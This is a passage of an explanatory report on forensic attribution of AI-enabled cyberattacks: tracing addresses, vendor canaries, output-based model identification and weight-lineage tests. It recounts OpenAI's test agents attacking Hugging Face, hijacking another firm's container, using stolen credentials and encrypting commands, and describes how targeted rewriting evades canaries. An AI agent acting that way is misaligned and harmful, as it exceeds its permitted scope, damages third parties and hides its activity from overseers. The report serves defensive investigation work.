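Almost everyone in these records has done nothing wrong. The text they send to a model can be extremely private and may concern people who never used the model. Companies told Anthropic that their data included privileged legal material and drug-safety reports, which only certain staff may see. A longer retention period gives employees, thieves and governments more time to misuse such material.

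Requiring cloud companies to keep records about every customer also raises a legal problem in Europe, where the EU Court of Justice has ruled on blanket data retention. Opponents can argue that the requirement would treat everyone as a potential suspect for the sake of a few investigations.

Retention also makes a breach worse. An intruder who copies a vendor's stored requests gets a month of its customers' work if the vendor keeps them for 30 days, and about 24 times as much if it keeps them for two years at the same rate of use. Identity records carry a different risk, because a thief can use names, addresses and card numbers directly for fraud. The proposed US rule would require providers to protect the records with methods such as encryption and limit access to employees who need it. Anthropic logs each time a reviewer reads retained text, and the reviewer can't alter the log. These measures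 reduce the danger but don't eliminate it as deleting the data would.

The reaction to Anthropic's 30-day minimum shows that customers take these risks seriously. The company worked on its alternative with more than 100 customers, including large banks, and gave up some control over the data to satisfy them. A much longer legal minimum for the text of requests would probably meet stronger resistance. It might also push some customers towards models they can run privately, which would leave no records with a vendor.

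Storing records also costs money. Azure charges for keeping management logs beyond the first 90 days, and Google Cloud advises customers to balance the detail in their flow logs against the cost of storing them. Keeping the text of requests or full network logs could be expensive.

One reply is to require long retention only for customers who use very large amounts of computation. This would exempt most people's records, but like Egan and Heim's identity checks, it would miss small fine-tuning jobs such as Reed's.

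Limiting the records to a few fields seems more promising. A provider could write 200 bytes per machine per hour, enough for an account number, the type and number of chips, and the times. For a million machines over two years, this comes to about 3.5 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. These records can still reveal plans that would be useful to a competitor, such as when a company started training a large model. But they contain no prompts, files or training data, and in some ways they are less intrusive than the sign-in addresses that the proposed rule would keep, which could show roughly where a person was each time they signed in.

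## Tracing an AI-enabled attack to the account that ran it

When the records still exist, investigators usually start with an internet address, which may be the quickest route to an account. But the address in a victim's log may belong to a machine that existed for only ten minutes, or to an innocent company whose computer the agent had taken over. Investigators also can't tell from the address which vendor, if any, was running the model.

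### From an address to an account

Suppose the agent that attacked the hospital on 12 October used a vendor's model, and the agent's software ran on a rented cloud machine. The hospital's server logged the address and time of each connection. Investigators would take four steps.

1. They look up the address in a public register, which names the company that controls it, in this case a cloud provider.
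2. They send the provider the address and the exact time. The provider searches its assignment records for the machine that had the address at that moment.
3. The provider finds the account that started the machine, using its management log or billing records.
4. It retrieves the account's identity, payment and sign-in records, which it will normally hand over only in response to a legal order.

The second step is easy to get wrong because providers reuse addresses. Say one customer's machine gave up the address at 03:10 and another customer's machine received it at 03:12. The attack took place at 03:09, but the hospital's clock was five minutes fast and recorded 03:14. The provider would correctly report who had the address at 03:14, but that customer would be innocent. Investigators can guard against this by checking the hospital's clock and looking up many connections. If several machines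 share an address, the provider also needs the port number to tell apart connections made at the same time, and the hospital may not have logged it.

An attacker can also use many machines for a few minutes each. Hugging Face reported that its attacker used "a swarm of short-lived sandboxes". A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that a hosting company can create for one task and then delete. Investigators have to repeat the lookup for each sandbox, and small errors in the time matter more because each one exists so briefly. The sandbox's disk has probably been deleted too, along with any software or keys the attacker left on it. If the hosting company rents its machines from a cloud provider, the provider's records will list the hosting company, and only that company can identify its customer.

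Relays cause a different problem: like Karen's computer in Lin's example, a relay passes on traffic from elsewhere, so the victim sees only the relay's address. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI describes how its agents took over a container (an isolated software environment) belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal, then sent requests through it. Anyone who traced those requests by address would have reached Modal, and then a customer who had no part in the attack.

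Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* describes another case, which the security company Sysdig observed in May 2026. An intruder, apparently an AI agent, used stolen cloud credentials to send requests from 11 IP addresses belonging to Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs customers' programs on Cloudflare's network. Looking up any of these addresses would identify Cloudflare, which would then have to work out whose program had sent the request.

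Investigators can ask the owner of a relay for its connection logs, then trace the address they find there. Each relay adds another log that someone may have deleted. If each of four owners had an 80 per cent chance of still having the right log, and the chances were independent, investigators would have a 41 per cent chance of tracing the whole route.

### What the victim and the vendor each see

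A successful address trace leads to the machine that ran the agent's software, but the model usually runs on the vendor's machines. The software sends the model a request that describes the task and what has happened so far, and the model returns the next command. The software runs that command against the hospital's server and includes the server's reply in the next request. An attack may involve thousands of these rounds.

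The hospital's logs therefore cover only the commands it received and the replies it sent, and the vendor's logs cover only the requests and the model's answers. The rented machine handles both kinds of traffic, but the attacker controls it.

Investigators who reach that machine before the attacker deletes it may find the key the software used to identify itself to the vendor. A network flow log might also show that the machine exchanged data with a particular vendor, which could then check which account sent requests from the machine's address. Otherwise, investigators need something that appears in both the victim's evidence and the vendor's.

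### How Hugging Face and OpenAI found the connection

In the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, OpenAI and Hugging Face had separate evidence of the same attack for several days. The earliest attacker action that Hugging Face later recovered was at 02:28 UTC on 9 July. Hugging Face cut the attacker's access on 13 July, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and also informed law enforcement. At that point, it didn't know whether the attacker had bypassed the safeguards on a vendor's model or used a freely downloadable model with no restrictions, in which case there might have been no vendor to ask.

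Hugging Face had unusually good evidence of what the agents did. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's later summary of its investigation. While stopping the intrusion, staff recovered some of the agents' logs from the hijacked outside sandbox that the agents were using as a base. They matched these with Hugging Face's own platform logs and reconstructed about 17,600 actions. The agents had encrypted many of their commands, but staff deciphered most of them with the help of GLM-5.2, a downloadable AI model. The sandbox contained some of the best evidence in the case, although it would have misled anyone who followed addresses alone.

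OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, the company's security monitoring raised an alert about unusual activity in its research network. Staff traced the activity to a test of the models' hacking abilities but had no sign yet of a connection with Hugging Face.

OpenAI learned on 20 July that its agents were responsible for the attack. Its staff were examining files that the agents had stored in an account at another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1, and found credentials for Hugging Face. When they asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, they learned that it had already replaced two of them because its attacker had taken them. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account in its own investigation. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.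 In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) says his favourite detail is that OpenAI discovered its responsibility by making this redundant request.

None of the three clues would have been conclusive alone. Two intruders can have the same stolen credentials. OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer, so the name of one of its servers might have appeared in Hugging Face's records for an innocent reason. The storage account belonged to someone whose credentials had leaked onto the internet, so other people could have used it too. All three clues together are much harder to explain as a coincidence, especially since OpenAI knew its agents had been using that storage account.

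The two companies made this link by talking to each other, a week after Hugging Face had cut the attacker's access. They did so without a legal order, and the subpoenas in the case came later. The main obstacle in July was the lack of a reason to compare OpenAI's evidence with Hugging Face's, rather than the records inside OpenAI. On 27 June, before the intrusion, OpenAI's staff had already linked suspicious activity on the research network to the same kind of test and decided that they didn't need to stop it.

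An attacker who meant to do harm would not have called the victim. The vendor might still have called, but only if it had noticed something wrong. The details of the match also come mainly from OpenAI. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that reviewed the models' behaviour with the evaluation group METR, says their review did not cover OpenAI's investigation process.

### Planting a signal for the vendor to find

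Chocron and colleagues propose creating such a link on purpose. Someone places a distinctive signal, called a canary, where the agent will read it. The agent's software passes the signal to the model, and the vendor can then search its logs for the canary.

An organisation that vendors already trust would run the process on behalf of victims. This authority could be a police force, a platform's abuse team or an infrastructure company. In the hospital's case, it might proceed as follows.

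1. It makes up a random code and puts it in the name of a file, in a folder that the agent is likely to open. It also sets an alarm that records when anyone lists the folder.
2. The agent lists the folder at 03:40. Its software sends the list of file names to the model to find out what to do next.
3. The authority sends the code to every participating vendor, with a time window of, say, 03:38 to 03:42. The window allows for delays and for differences between clocks.
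4. Each vendor searches the sessions that were active in that window. The one whose model the agent was using finds the code and looks up the account.
5. That vendor can warn the customer, suspend the account, or give the authority the result for further investigation. Disclosing the customer's identity may require a legal order.

The vendor runs the search itself, so the authority doesn't see other customers' requests. The authority also doesn't need to know in advance which vendor to ask, but the method fails if the right vendor doesn't take part.

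A code like this is an exact-text canary, because the vendor searches for the exact characters the authority planted. A code of six random letters and digits has about 2.2 billion possible values (36^6), so it is very unlikely to appear by chance in a four-minute window. The match can fail, however, if an agent that takes telephone calls mishears the code or one that summarises long documents leaves it out. An attacker can also have the incoming text reworded before the model sees it.

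For that situation, Chocron and colleagues developed meaning-based canaries. The signal is a property of the content, such as a caller's mood, the topic of a conversation or the apparent purpose of a web page. Such a property can survive rewording. For example, an angry complaint can still be angry after it is paraphrased. The vendor checks each session with a classifier, a program trained to recognise these properties.

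A single property, such as the caller being angry, can't identify a session because many callers share it. The authority therefore chooses several properties at random from a longer list, plants them all, and tells only the vendors which ones it chose. A session matches if the vendor finds at least a set number of them. Suppose each property occurs in 10 per cent of ordinary conversations, independently of the others, and 10,000 sessions were active in the window. A search for one property would return about 1,000 innocent sessions, while a search for at least three out of five would return about 86.

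The random selection also makes the canary harder to remove. In one test, the authority planted five properties from a list of 30 and required three of them for a match. An attacker who didn't know which five were planted and stripped 15 of the 30 from everything the agent read would escape a match half the time. To be sure of escaping, the attacker would have to strip 28. Chocron and colleagues choose properties that the agent needs for its task, so removing them makes the agent worse at its job.

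The authority has to get the canary to the agent in time. This is easy with a scam agent that answers messages, since the authority can write to it. An agent that chooses its own targets is harder to reach because the authority has to guess where it will go next. If the guess is wrong, the agent never reads the canary and the search finds nothing.

A victim may also be unwilling to wait. The hospital's staff would want the agent out of their network at once, while the authority would want it to stay until it had read one more file. Organisations could reduce this conflict by planting suitable files before any attack.

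Investigators may be able to search even if nobody planted a canary. Chocron and colleagues count any long enough piece of the agent's input as an exact-text canary if it is unique within the time window. If the hospital's server puts a unique number in each reply and records it, investigators could give vendors some of those numbers after the attack. They would have to do so before the vendor deleted the text, which may mean within 30 days.

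### How well the canaries worked

Chocron and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of agent, using simulated logs.

- For agents that hold conversations, they generated 200,000 artificial conversations of 12 turns each and added canaries to the human side.
- For agents that read web pages, they added canaries to 10,000 real pages and compared them with about 200,000 unmarked ones.
- For agents that attack websites, they built an agent on a small language model with 9 billion weights and gave it 15 hacking exercises, with canaries in the pages it had to read.

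Exact-text canaries worked almost perfectly when nobody tried to remove them. The search found every reference code in the conversations and every random identifier in the hacking exercises. Canaries on web pages were less reliable because agents often discard parts of a page before passing it to the model. Even when another language model extracted the content, the most durable canaries survived more than 60 per cent of the time. In the hacking exercises, codes in file names and visible text were more likely to survive filtering than codes in hidden parts of the page.

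The table gives the results for meaning-based canaries when the authority planted five properties. "Reworded" means a program rephrased everything the agent read. "Targeted rewriting" means the program also had the full list of possible properties, without any indication of which five the authority had chosen.

| Agent | Properties needed for a match | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched | Found when reworded | Found after targeted rewriting |
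|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% | 83.1% | 19.2% |
| Web reading | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% | 96.2% | 93.9% |
| Website attack | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 92.9% | 71.4% |

General rewording did little damage to the canaries except in conversations. Targeted rewriting defeated most of the conversation canaries, probably because a short message expresses each property in only one or two places, while a web page repeats its purpose in headings, menus and text. An authority could make targeted rewriting harder by writing a new list for each case, but Chocron and colleagues designed the method assuming that the attacker knows the list.

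Chocron and colleagues also measured how much rewriting hindered the attacker. In conversations with nine planted properties, targeted rewriting made messages more than twice as long and lost over a quarter of the names and numbers in them. In the hacking exercises, it cut the agent's success rate from 39 to 17 per cent with six planted properties, and from 31 to 9 per cent with seven. There is a trade-off between hiding and succeeding, but these tests used different numbers of properties from those in the table, so we can't tell from them how much success an attacker would give up by reducing detection to 19.2 per cent.

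False matches would be a serious problem at a large vendor. With 10,000 active sessions, the conversation test would return about 150 innocent sessions along with the right one, and the web test would return more than 1,000. A stricter threshold reduces these numbers but misses more of the sessions that investigators want. When the authority planted nine properties in conversations and required six for a match, the search wrongly matched only 0.2 per cent of unmarked sessions, or 20 in 10,000, but found only 79 per cent of the marked ones.

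Repeating the test could help more. If the authority planted a new set of five properties on three occasions, and false matches were independent, the 150 innocent sessions would fall to about two after the second round and almost certainly none after the third. The agent's account would have about a 90 per cent chance of matching all three times. In practice, false matches may not be independent. For example, a company that uses a model to answer complaints will have many angry callers every time the vendor looks. The authority would also need to reach the agent three times.

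Some of the measured rates may be too favourable. Chocron and colleagues point out that the marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the classifier more text to work with. They didn't run a comparison with equal lengths. They measured false matches for the hacking agent on only 150 sessions, so one more false match would raise the rate by about 0.7 percentage points. They also chose one of the classifier's settings for that agent after seeing the results.

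The computation needed for a search depends mainly on how many sessions were active in the window, not on the total size of the vendor's log. In tests on 2,000 to 13,000 web documents, the time for an exact-text search grew in proportion to the number of documents. Searching tokens, the short pieces into which a model divides text, was about twice as fast as searching individual characters. Vendors can also divide the work among many machines. These results make exact-text search look practical, although 13,000 documents is a small number for a large vendor and nobody tested the method on a real vendor's logs. A meaning-based search takes more computation because a classifier has to examine every session. If the classifier works on the model's internal calculations instead of the text, the vendor must also have saved those calculations.

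A narrow window therefore reduces both the vendor's work and the number of false matches. If the authority knows only the hour in which the agent read the canary, rather than a four-minute window, the vendor has to search roughly 15 times as many sessions and can expect roughly 15 times as many false matches.

The method also assumes that the vendor keeps requests linked to accounts, searches them honestly and doesn't warn the customer. If the customer has a zero-retention contract, the vendor may have nothing to search. In the Hugging Face case, the agents were running in OpenAI's own tests, so a search of customers' accounts alone would probably have missed them. A vendor would have to search its internal use of models as well.

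A match identifies the account whose session contained the canary, but that account may have been stolen. Chocron and colleagues want vendors to review matches before acting on them, and to require stronger evidence when a mistake would do more harm. A vendor might reasonably warn a customer on evidence far too weak to justify a police search.

### Identifying the model from what it wrote

Sometimes the attack is over, the rented machines are gone, and nobody can match any text with a vendor's logs. Investigators may still have messages, code or commands that the agent wrote, and these might identify the model.

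Cebrian, Abeliuk and Telle (2024) argue in *Can adversarial attacks by large language models be attributed?* that identifying the model behind a text can be impossible, even with unlimited text. They treat a model as the set of all texts it can produce. An investigator sees one text after another and succeeds if they eventually name the right model and never change their answer after that. This is a standard problem in learning theory that the computer scientist E. Mark Gold set out in 1967.

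One example from Cebrian and colleagues uses only strings of the letter x. One model can produce strings of any length, and for every whole number there is another model that can produce strings only up to that length. If the longest string seen so far has 500 letters, it could have come from the unlimited model or from the model with a limit of 500. A longer string would rule out the second model, but there is always another with a higher limit. The researchers argue that fine-tuning creates a similar situation, because someone can always train a model to reproduce the texts an investigator has seen.

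They distinguish four cases, based on whether the list of possible models is finite and whether the models assign probabilities to their texts. If the list is infinite, identification can fail with or without probabilities. If the list is finite and the models differ in which texts they can produce, the investigator will eventually succeed. If the list is finite and the models assign probabilities, the investigator can fail, because two models may be able to produce exactly the same texts and differ only in how often they produce each one. Real language models are close to this last case, since they give almost any text at least a tiny probability.

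The result depends on Gold's strong assumption that texts can arrive in any order and with any amount of repetition, so an investigator learns nothing from how often they appear. But frequencies in ordinary output are informative. If one model begins 20 per cent of its answers with a certain word and another begins 1 per cent that way, a hundred answers will usually be enough to tell them apart. The proof is a good reason to distrust claims of certainty, particularly when an attacker may have selected or rewritten the text, but it doesn't show that investigators will usually fail.

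Later experiments support the more optimistic view, at least for short lists of models. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a program that learns to recognise which of five chat systems wrote a text. It was right 97.1 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026), which summarises this work, adds that it was still right 88.9 per cent of the time after the researchers shuffled the words. Formatting alone, such as headings and lists, was enough for 73.1 per cent accuracy. Much of the signal therefore comes from vocabulary and layout, which an attacker can change fairly easily.

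*Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models* (2025) deals with computer code, which is closer to what investigators would have after an attack. Its method is a statistical test of whether a collection of samples came from a given model. In some settings, the test had a better than 90 per cent chance of scoring the right model's code above other code, and it gave good results with as few as 1,000 samples. Hugging Face recovered far more actions than that, but they came from two different OpenAI models, so a test that assumes a single source could give a confusing result.

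Accuracy falls when the model that wrote the text isn't on the investigators' list. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) notes that earlier detection methods became less reliable with models that were new to them, and that attribution doesn't always carry over from one language to another. A program built to recognize five models will name one of them even when a sixth wrote the text, unless its designers allow it to answer "none of these". Investigators can learn more if the agent is still active and replies to messages. *Forty Questions* (2026) used one-word answers to check 96 online services that offered models, and 92 matched the model they claimed to provide. The next section covers this kind of questioning.

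Cebrian and colleagues estimated that the number of possible models was doubling about every six months, even counting at most one new round of fine-tuning for each published model. At that rate, 1,000 candidates would become 16,000 in two years. They also estimated that comparing a text of 100,000 tokens with every known model would take minutes on the fastest supercomputer. That seems practical for investigating one serious attack. They present it as an obstacle, which it would be for anyone checking a whole country's AI-generated text. Investigators would have more trouble getting access to private models for the comparison.

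Investigators may not need to distinguish between thousands of fine-tuned models. If they only want to know which vendor to contact, recognising the vendor's family of models is enough. Even if the answer is only probably right, the hospital could use it to decide where to send its first preservation request while the vendor still has the text.

But output alone can't identify the account. Thousands of customers may use the same model on the same day, and their agents may write in much the same way. If the model is freely downloadable, several vendors may offer it, or the attacker may have run it privately. Investigators would still need the vendor's logs to find the account, so this method is most useful for choosing whose logs to search.

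### Investigating with full, partial or no access

In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) propose a general procedure for investigating AI incidents, based on how much of the system investigators can reach. With white-box (full) access, investigators have the model's weights, its training data and the records of how the developer made it. With grey-box (partial) access, they have the logs, instructions and stored documents of the system that used the model, but not the model itself. With black-box (no internal) access, they can examine only the system's inputs and outputs. At each level, the procedure has four phases: collecting evidence, preserving it, analysing it and reporting the findings.

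In one example, a financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's developer has full access, so it traces the behaviour to tampered training examples and can report this with high confidence. The firm has only its own logs and documents, which rule out some other explanations, so its confidence is medium. An outside regulator can show that the assistant behaved badly but can't establish why, so it must report any cause with low confidence.

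These levels of confidence apply to why a model did something, not to who was using it. A vendor's request logs are more useful than the weights for identifying the user, even though Dehghantanha and Homayoun class such logs as partial access. An employee who can search the logs might find the account in minutes without ever seeing the weights.

The procedure's advice on what to collect first applies to both questions. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank nine kinds of evidence by how quickly they disappear. The contents of the chips' memory come first, since the next request may overwrite them. The full text given to the model comes next, followed by network traffic in transit and the ordinary memory of the machines involved. Logs last longer, and weights and training data last longest. The hospital would therefore save its own network traffic and the memory of affected machines before anything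 on a disk.

The model may change before anyone can examine it. Vendors update and withdraw models, sometimes without announcing it, so investigators who test the current version may not be testing the one used in the attack. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for a verifiable, dated record that ties each piece of behaviour to the exact version and settings that produced it. No standard tool yet provides such a record. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI moved the checkpoints of the internal research model behind most of the activity, along with those of closely related models, into restricted storage. Investigators should be able to examine that model later, but outsiders would have to trust that OpenAI had stored the right checkpoints.

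Nobody has yet tried the procedure on a collection of real investigations, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun call it "a first scaffold, not a validated standard". The Hugging Face case would test its categories, because the company had an unusual mix of evidence. Hugging Face had no access to the model, and on 16 July it didn't know which model to ask for, but it had recovered a large part of the agents' own logs. Under the procedure, normally only a system's operator would have those logs.

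## Identifying an unknown or leaked model from its weights and answers

An AI agent's writing can suggest which vendor to contact, but investigators can learn more if they have the model's weights or can question the model. Suppose they download the file that someone posted in June 2026, which contains Reed's fine-tuned weights. The uploader's profile doesn't say where the model came from, which is common. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites an earlier finding that more than 60 per cent of models on Hugging Face name no parent model. Nobody verifies the parents that other uploaders name.

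Investigators use a lineage test to check whether model B derives from model A or was trained independently. If Reed's file matched a published model with 8 billion weights, investigators would know what he started from, and could ignore any training job that ended before that model came out. The match wouldn't identify Reed, because thousands of people may have downloaded the same model. Tying the file to his ten-hour job takes other tests, which the next section covers.

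### Why a fine-tuned model resembles its parent

A developer begins training a model with random weights. Many different sets of weights work equally well, and the random start strongly influences which set the model ends up with. Two models trained on the same data from different random weights may give similar answers, but their weights won't match.

Fine-tuning starts from finished weights and usually changes them only slightly, so most of the parent model's arrangement of weights survives, and it can survive a great deal of further training. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) could still recognise Meta's Llama 2 as the ancestor of Llemma, a mathematics model, after further training on 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2.

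Distillation trains one model (the student) on the answers of another (the teacher). A student that starts from its own random weights learns the teacher's behaviour without inheriting its weights, so Zhu and colleagues count it as independent of the teacher. Even when a weights test shows that two models are independent, the maker of one may still have copied the other's behaviour.

### Comparing two sets of weights

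*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) describes a test that compares two models without running either. It applies to models made of a stack of similar blocks, as most language models are. Within each block, one table of weights, W₁, turns d numbers into a longer list of hidden values. A second table, W₂, turns those back into d numbers, which the model adds to the block's input. The test has five steps.

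1. For each block, multiply the two tables to get a single table with d rows and d columns: M = W₂W₁.
2. Remove the part that unrelated models share. Training gives M an unusually strong diagonal in any model of this design, so the test subtracts the diagonal's average: R = M − (tr(M)/d)I. Here tr(M) is the sum of the diagonal, and I is a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.
3. Pair each block of model A with the most similar block of model B, using each block once. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two tables have the same pattern and about 0 when their patterns are unrelated.
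4. Average the similarities over all n blocks: score(A, B) = (1/n) Σ cos(Rᵢᴬ, Rᵢᴮ).
5. Declare a match only if the score is higher than that of every model known to be unrelated to A.

For example, suppose M has the rows (3, 1) and (0, 5). The diagonal averages 4, so R has the rows (−1, 1) and (0, 1). If fine-tuning shifts M to (3.1, 0.9) and (0, 5.1), the new R is (−1, 0.9) and (0, 1), and its similarity to the original R is 0.999. An unrelated model might have the rows (5, 2) and (0, 3), which give a similarity of 0. In a real model with d = 4,096, each table has about 17 million entries, and chance resemblances almost cancel out.

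Multiplying the tables also protects against a simple way to disguise a model. Someone can reorder a block's hidden values without changing what the model does. This ruins a direct comparison of the weights but leaves M unchanged. When Thakur and Khoury reordered four public models in this way, direct comparison lost more than 93 per cent of its signal and their score barely changed.

They tested the method on two benchmarks of very small models, with 51 related and 46 unrelated pairs in total. Within each benchmark, every related pair scored higher than every unrelated one. They then compared Llama 2 with ten public models of similar design. Meta's chat version scored 0.995 and Vicuna, another fine-tune, scored 0.996. Code Llama, which had much more additional training, scored 0.336. None of the seven independent models scored above 0.0004. In the benchmark of small language models, student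 models trained by distillation scored about 0.002, no higher than unrelated models.

These gaps are very wide, but they don't establish a low error rate. With n unrelated models for comparison, the rule in step 5 guarantees only that the false-match rate is at most 1/(n + 1). With seven models, that limit is 1 in 8. Guaranteeing 1 in 1,000 would take 999 independently trained models of the same shape, and there probably aren't that many.

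Zhu and colleagues get around this by using the order of the hidden values. A random start doesn't favour any order, so hidden value 17 in one model has no particular connection with hidden value 17 in an independent model. Their test pairs each hidden value in model A with the most similar one in model B, then calculates the probability that their positions would match so well by chance. This doesn't require a collection of unrelated models. Among 210 pairs of public models, the test picked out all 69 related pairs, with probabilities below about 10^-307, too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent. However, reordering the hidden values defeats the test. Their second version tolerates reordering and also gave reliable results, but its probabilities are not mathematically exact.

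For a first search, modelDNA may be more practical. It reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a model instead of the whole file, takes about two minutes, and compares the result with a database of 37 base models. Bin Adil and Aamir tested it on 15 public models, and it ranked the right parent first for all 13 whose makers had documented the parent. It produced no false matches in 107 comparisons with unrelated models. It can also analyse a model made by blending several others. For one blend with published proportions of 36, 34 and 30 per cent, it estimated 37, 35 and 29, though it needed a list of possible parents.

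Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation the worst mistake a tool for tracing a model's origin can make. In July 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied that its model was derived from Alibaba's. People argued about the number for days before anyone showed that unrelated models usually score 0.3 to 0.7 on the same measure, and no neutral party could repeat the analysis. modelDNA therefore prints the scores of unrelated models beside every result and gives no verdict when the evidence is weak.

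A weights test can identify a parent model only if investigators have a copy of it. If Reed had started from a company's private model, only that company could run the comparison. Developers could make this easier by registering fingerprints in advance. A modelDNA fingerprint takes up about 1.5 megabytes and doesn't contain the full weights. *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (2026) recommends a registry of this kind for image generators. Investigators might also identify the developer by comparing the model with a related one that the developer has published. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) compares how the overall magnitude of the weights varies from layer to layer. In tests on more than 110 pairs of models, this helped to distinguish models of different sizes in the same series from models by unrelated developers, which earlier weights tests often confused.

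### Putting questions to a model

Someone with a leaked model may offer it through a chat service without releasing the weights, so investigators can see only its answers. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) look for mistakes that models share, much as a teacher might suspect copying when two pupils give the same odd wrong answers.

The test starts with 3,000 multiple-choice questions from a public exam set. It keeps questions that the source model gets wrong, provided that the model chooses the same wrong option with confidence in whatever order the options appear, and that an unrelated model seldom chooses it. From these it selects the best 40. It then asks the suspect model each question four times, rotating the options, and calculates

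A = (answers that match the source model's choice) / (K × C),

where K is the number of questions and C the number of options. With 40 questions and four options, A is the share of 160 answers that match. An answer that the program can't read counts as a mismatch.

In one example, a fine-tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B chose the same answer as the original on 39 of the 40 questions, while an unrelated model did so on 10, as many as random guessing would produce. With 40 questions picked at random, the gap was much smaller, with 32 matches for the fine-tuned version and 21 for the unrelated model.

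Zhang and colleagues tried Stemma on 770 pairs of models, 98 of them related. With the threshold set so that 1 per cent of unrelated pairs matched, it detected 87.8 per cent of related pairs, while four earlier tests detected between 7 and 19 per cent. Much of the difference came from the format of the questions, because the earlier tests do badly when one model receives plain text and the other receives chat messages. When both received plain text, the best earlier test detected 81.6 per cent and Stemma 89.8 per cent.

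The 1 per cent rate is based on only six or seven false matches among 672 unrelated pairs. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the suspect model's operator isn't trying to evade the test, and they say the test should not be the sole basis for an accusation.

Answers also depend on settings that the operator controls, such as how much randomness the model uses. In *DistDNA*, Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that changing this setting could alter a model's answers as much as replacing the model. They therefore recorded each known model under several settings and collected four answers to each of 20 questions. Their method picked the right model out of 115 in 81 per cent of tests, or 90 per cent with a trained classifier. The right model was always among the 115, which investigators can't assume in a real case.

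Similar answers don't prove that two models share weights, because the similarity can also come from shared training data. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compared models' most likely next words after 250 prompts. The average overlap was 0.48 between models that were trained on identical data but shared no weights, higher than the 0.39 between fine-tuned models and their true parents.

The test also had trouble telling a model's parent from its other relatives. Wu and colleagues tried it on five models that the Chinese company DeepSeek had made by training published models on answers from its own R1 model, so each had one parent by weights and another by behaviour. The test ranked the parent by weights in the top two all five times, but first only once.

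### Using the order of the training data

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that language models memorize recent training examples slightly better than earlier ones. Developers normally shuffle their examples before training. If a suspect model predicts the later examples in developer A's shuffled order slightly better than the earlier ones, it probably derives from A's model.

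To run the test, the developer takes a large random sample of its training examples. For each example xᵢ, it records the position tᵢ in the training order and the probability P_B(xᵢ) that the suspect model B assigns to it. It then calculates the rank correlation between log P_B(xᵢ) and tᵢ. A positive correlation means that B tends to assign higher probability to examples that came later in the training order.

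The p-value is the probability of seeing a correlation at least this large if B were independent of A's training run. Because A shuffled its examples at random, an independent model would not score systematically higher on the later ones, whatever data it was trained on. Even a tiny correlation can be strong evidence if the sample is large enough. With a correlation of 0.01, 10,000 examples give a p-value of about 0.16, which is weak evidence, while a million examples give about 10^-23.

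Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of models from the open Pythia and OLMo families. The p-value was at most about 10^-8 in all but six cases. The test also revealed an apparent mistake in the documentation of pythia-2.8b-deduped, a popular research model. Its makers said they had trained it on a dataset with duplicates removed, but its pattern of memorization matched the order of the original dataset, with a p-value of 10^-60.

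The chance that two models are unrelated depends on how plausible a connection was beforehand as well as on the p-value, so a p-value of 10^-8 doesn't mean that chance is 1 in 100 million. A low p-value also doesn't prove that someone copied the weights, because a model trained on model A's answers wouldn't be fully independent of A's training run either.

The test can work through a service that returns only text, and Kuditipudi and colleagues also developed two versions for text that the investigators did not prompt. The first looks for phrases from the training data and needs several hundred thousand tokens. The second repeats the last part of training for A's model on reshuffled data, then checks whether the text fits the original model better than the retrained copies. With 640 tokens from a model with 7 billion weights, the second version's median p-value was about 0.001. A vendor might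 use it to check whether its model wrote the messages left after an attack, but in tests on tiny models it became unreliable after fairly heavy fine-tuning.

All these versions need a record of the training order, which the developer may not have kept or may not want to disclose. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing only part of it, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles.

### When there are thousands of possible parents

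Suppose investigators compare Reed's file with 2,000 published models, one of which is its true parent. Before the test, each model is equally likely to be the parent. The test detects a true parent 95 per cent of the time and wrongly matches an unrelated model 1 time in 1,000.

On average, the search will produce 0.95 correct matches and 1,999 × 0.001, or about 2, false ones. The chance that a particular match is correct is therefore

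0.95 / (0.95 + 1.999) ≈ 32 per cent.

This applies to a match on its own. If investigators complete all 2,000 comparisons and find only one match, the chance that it is correct rises to about 90 per cent, assuming that false matches are independent. Only about one search in seven would produce a single match. If the true parent isn't on the list, every match is false.

The table shows how the result changes with the number of candidates and the false-match rate. It assumes 95 per cent detection throughout.

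| Possible parents | 1 false match in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 49% | 91% | 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 5% | 32% | 98% |

Using other evidence to narrow the list of candidates can therefore help as much as a better test. If the file's format and size leave only ten plausible parent models, a test with a false-match rate of 1 in 1,000 is accurate enough for most purposes. Stemma's measured rate of 1 in 100 would be almost useless for searching 2,000 models but reasonable for checking one that investigators already suspect.

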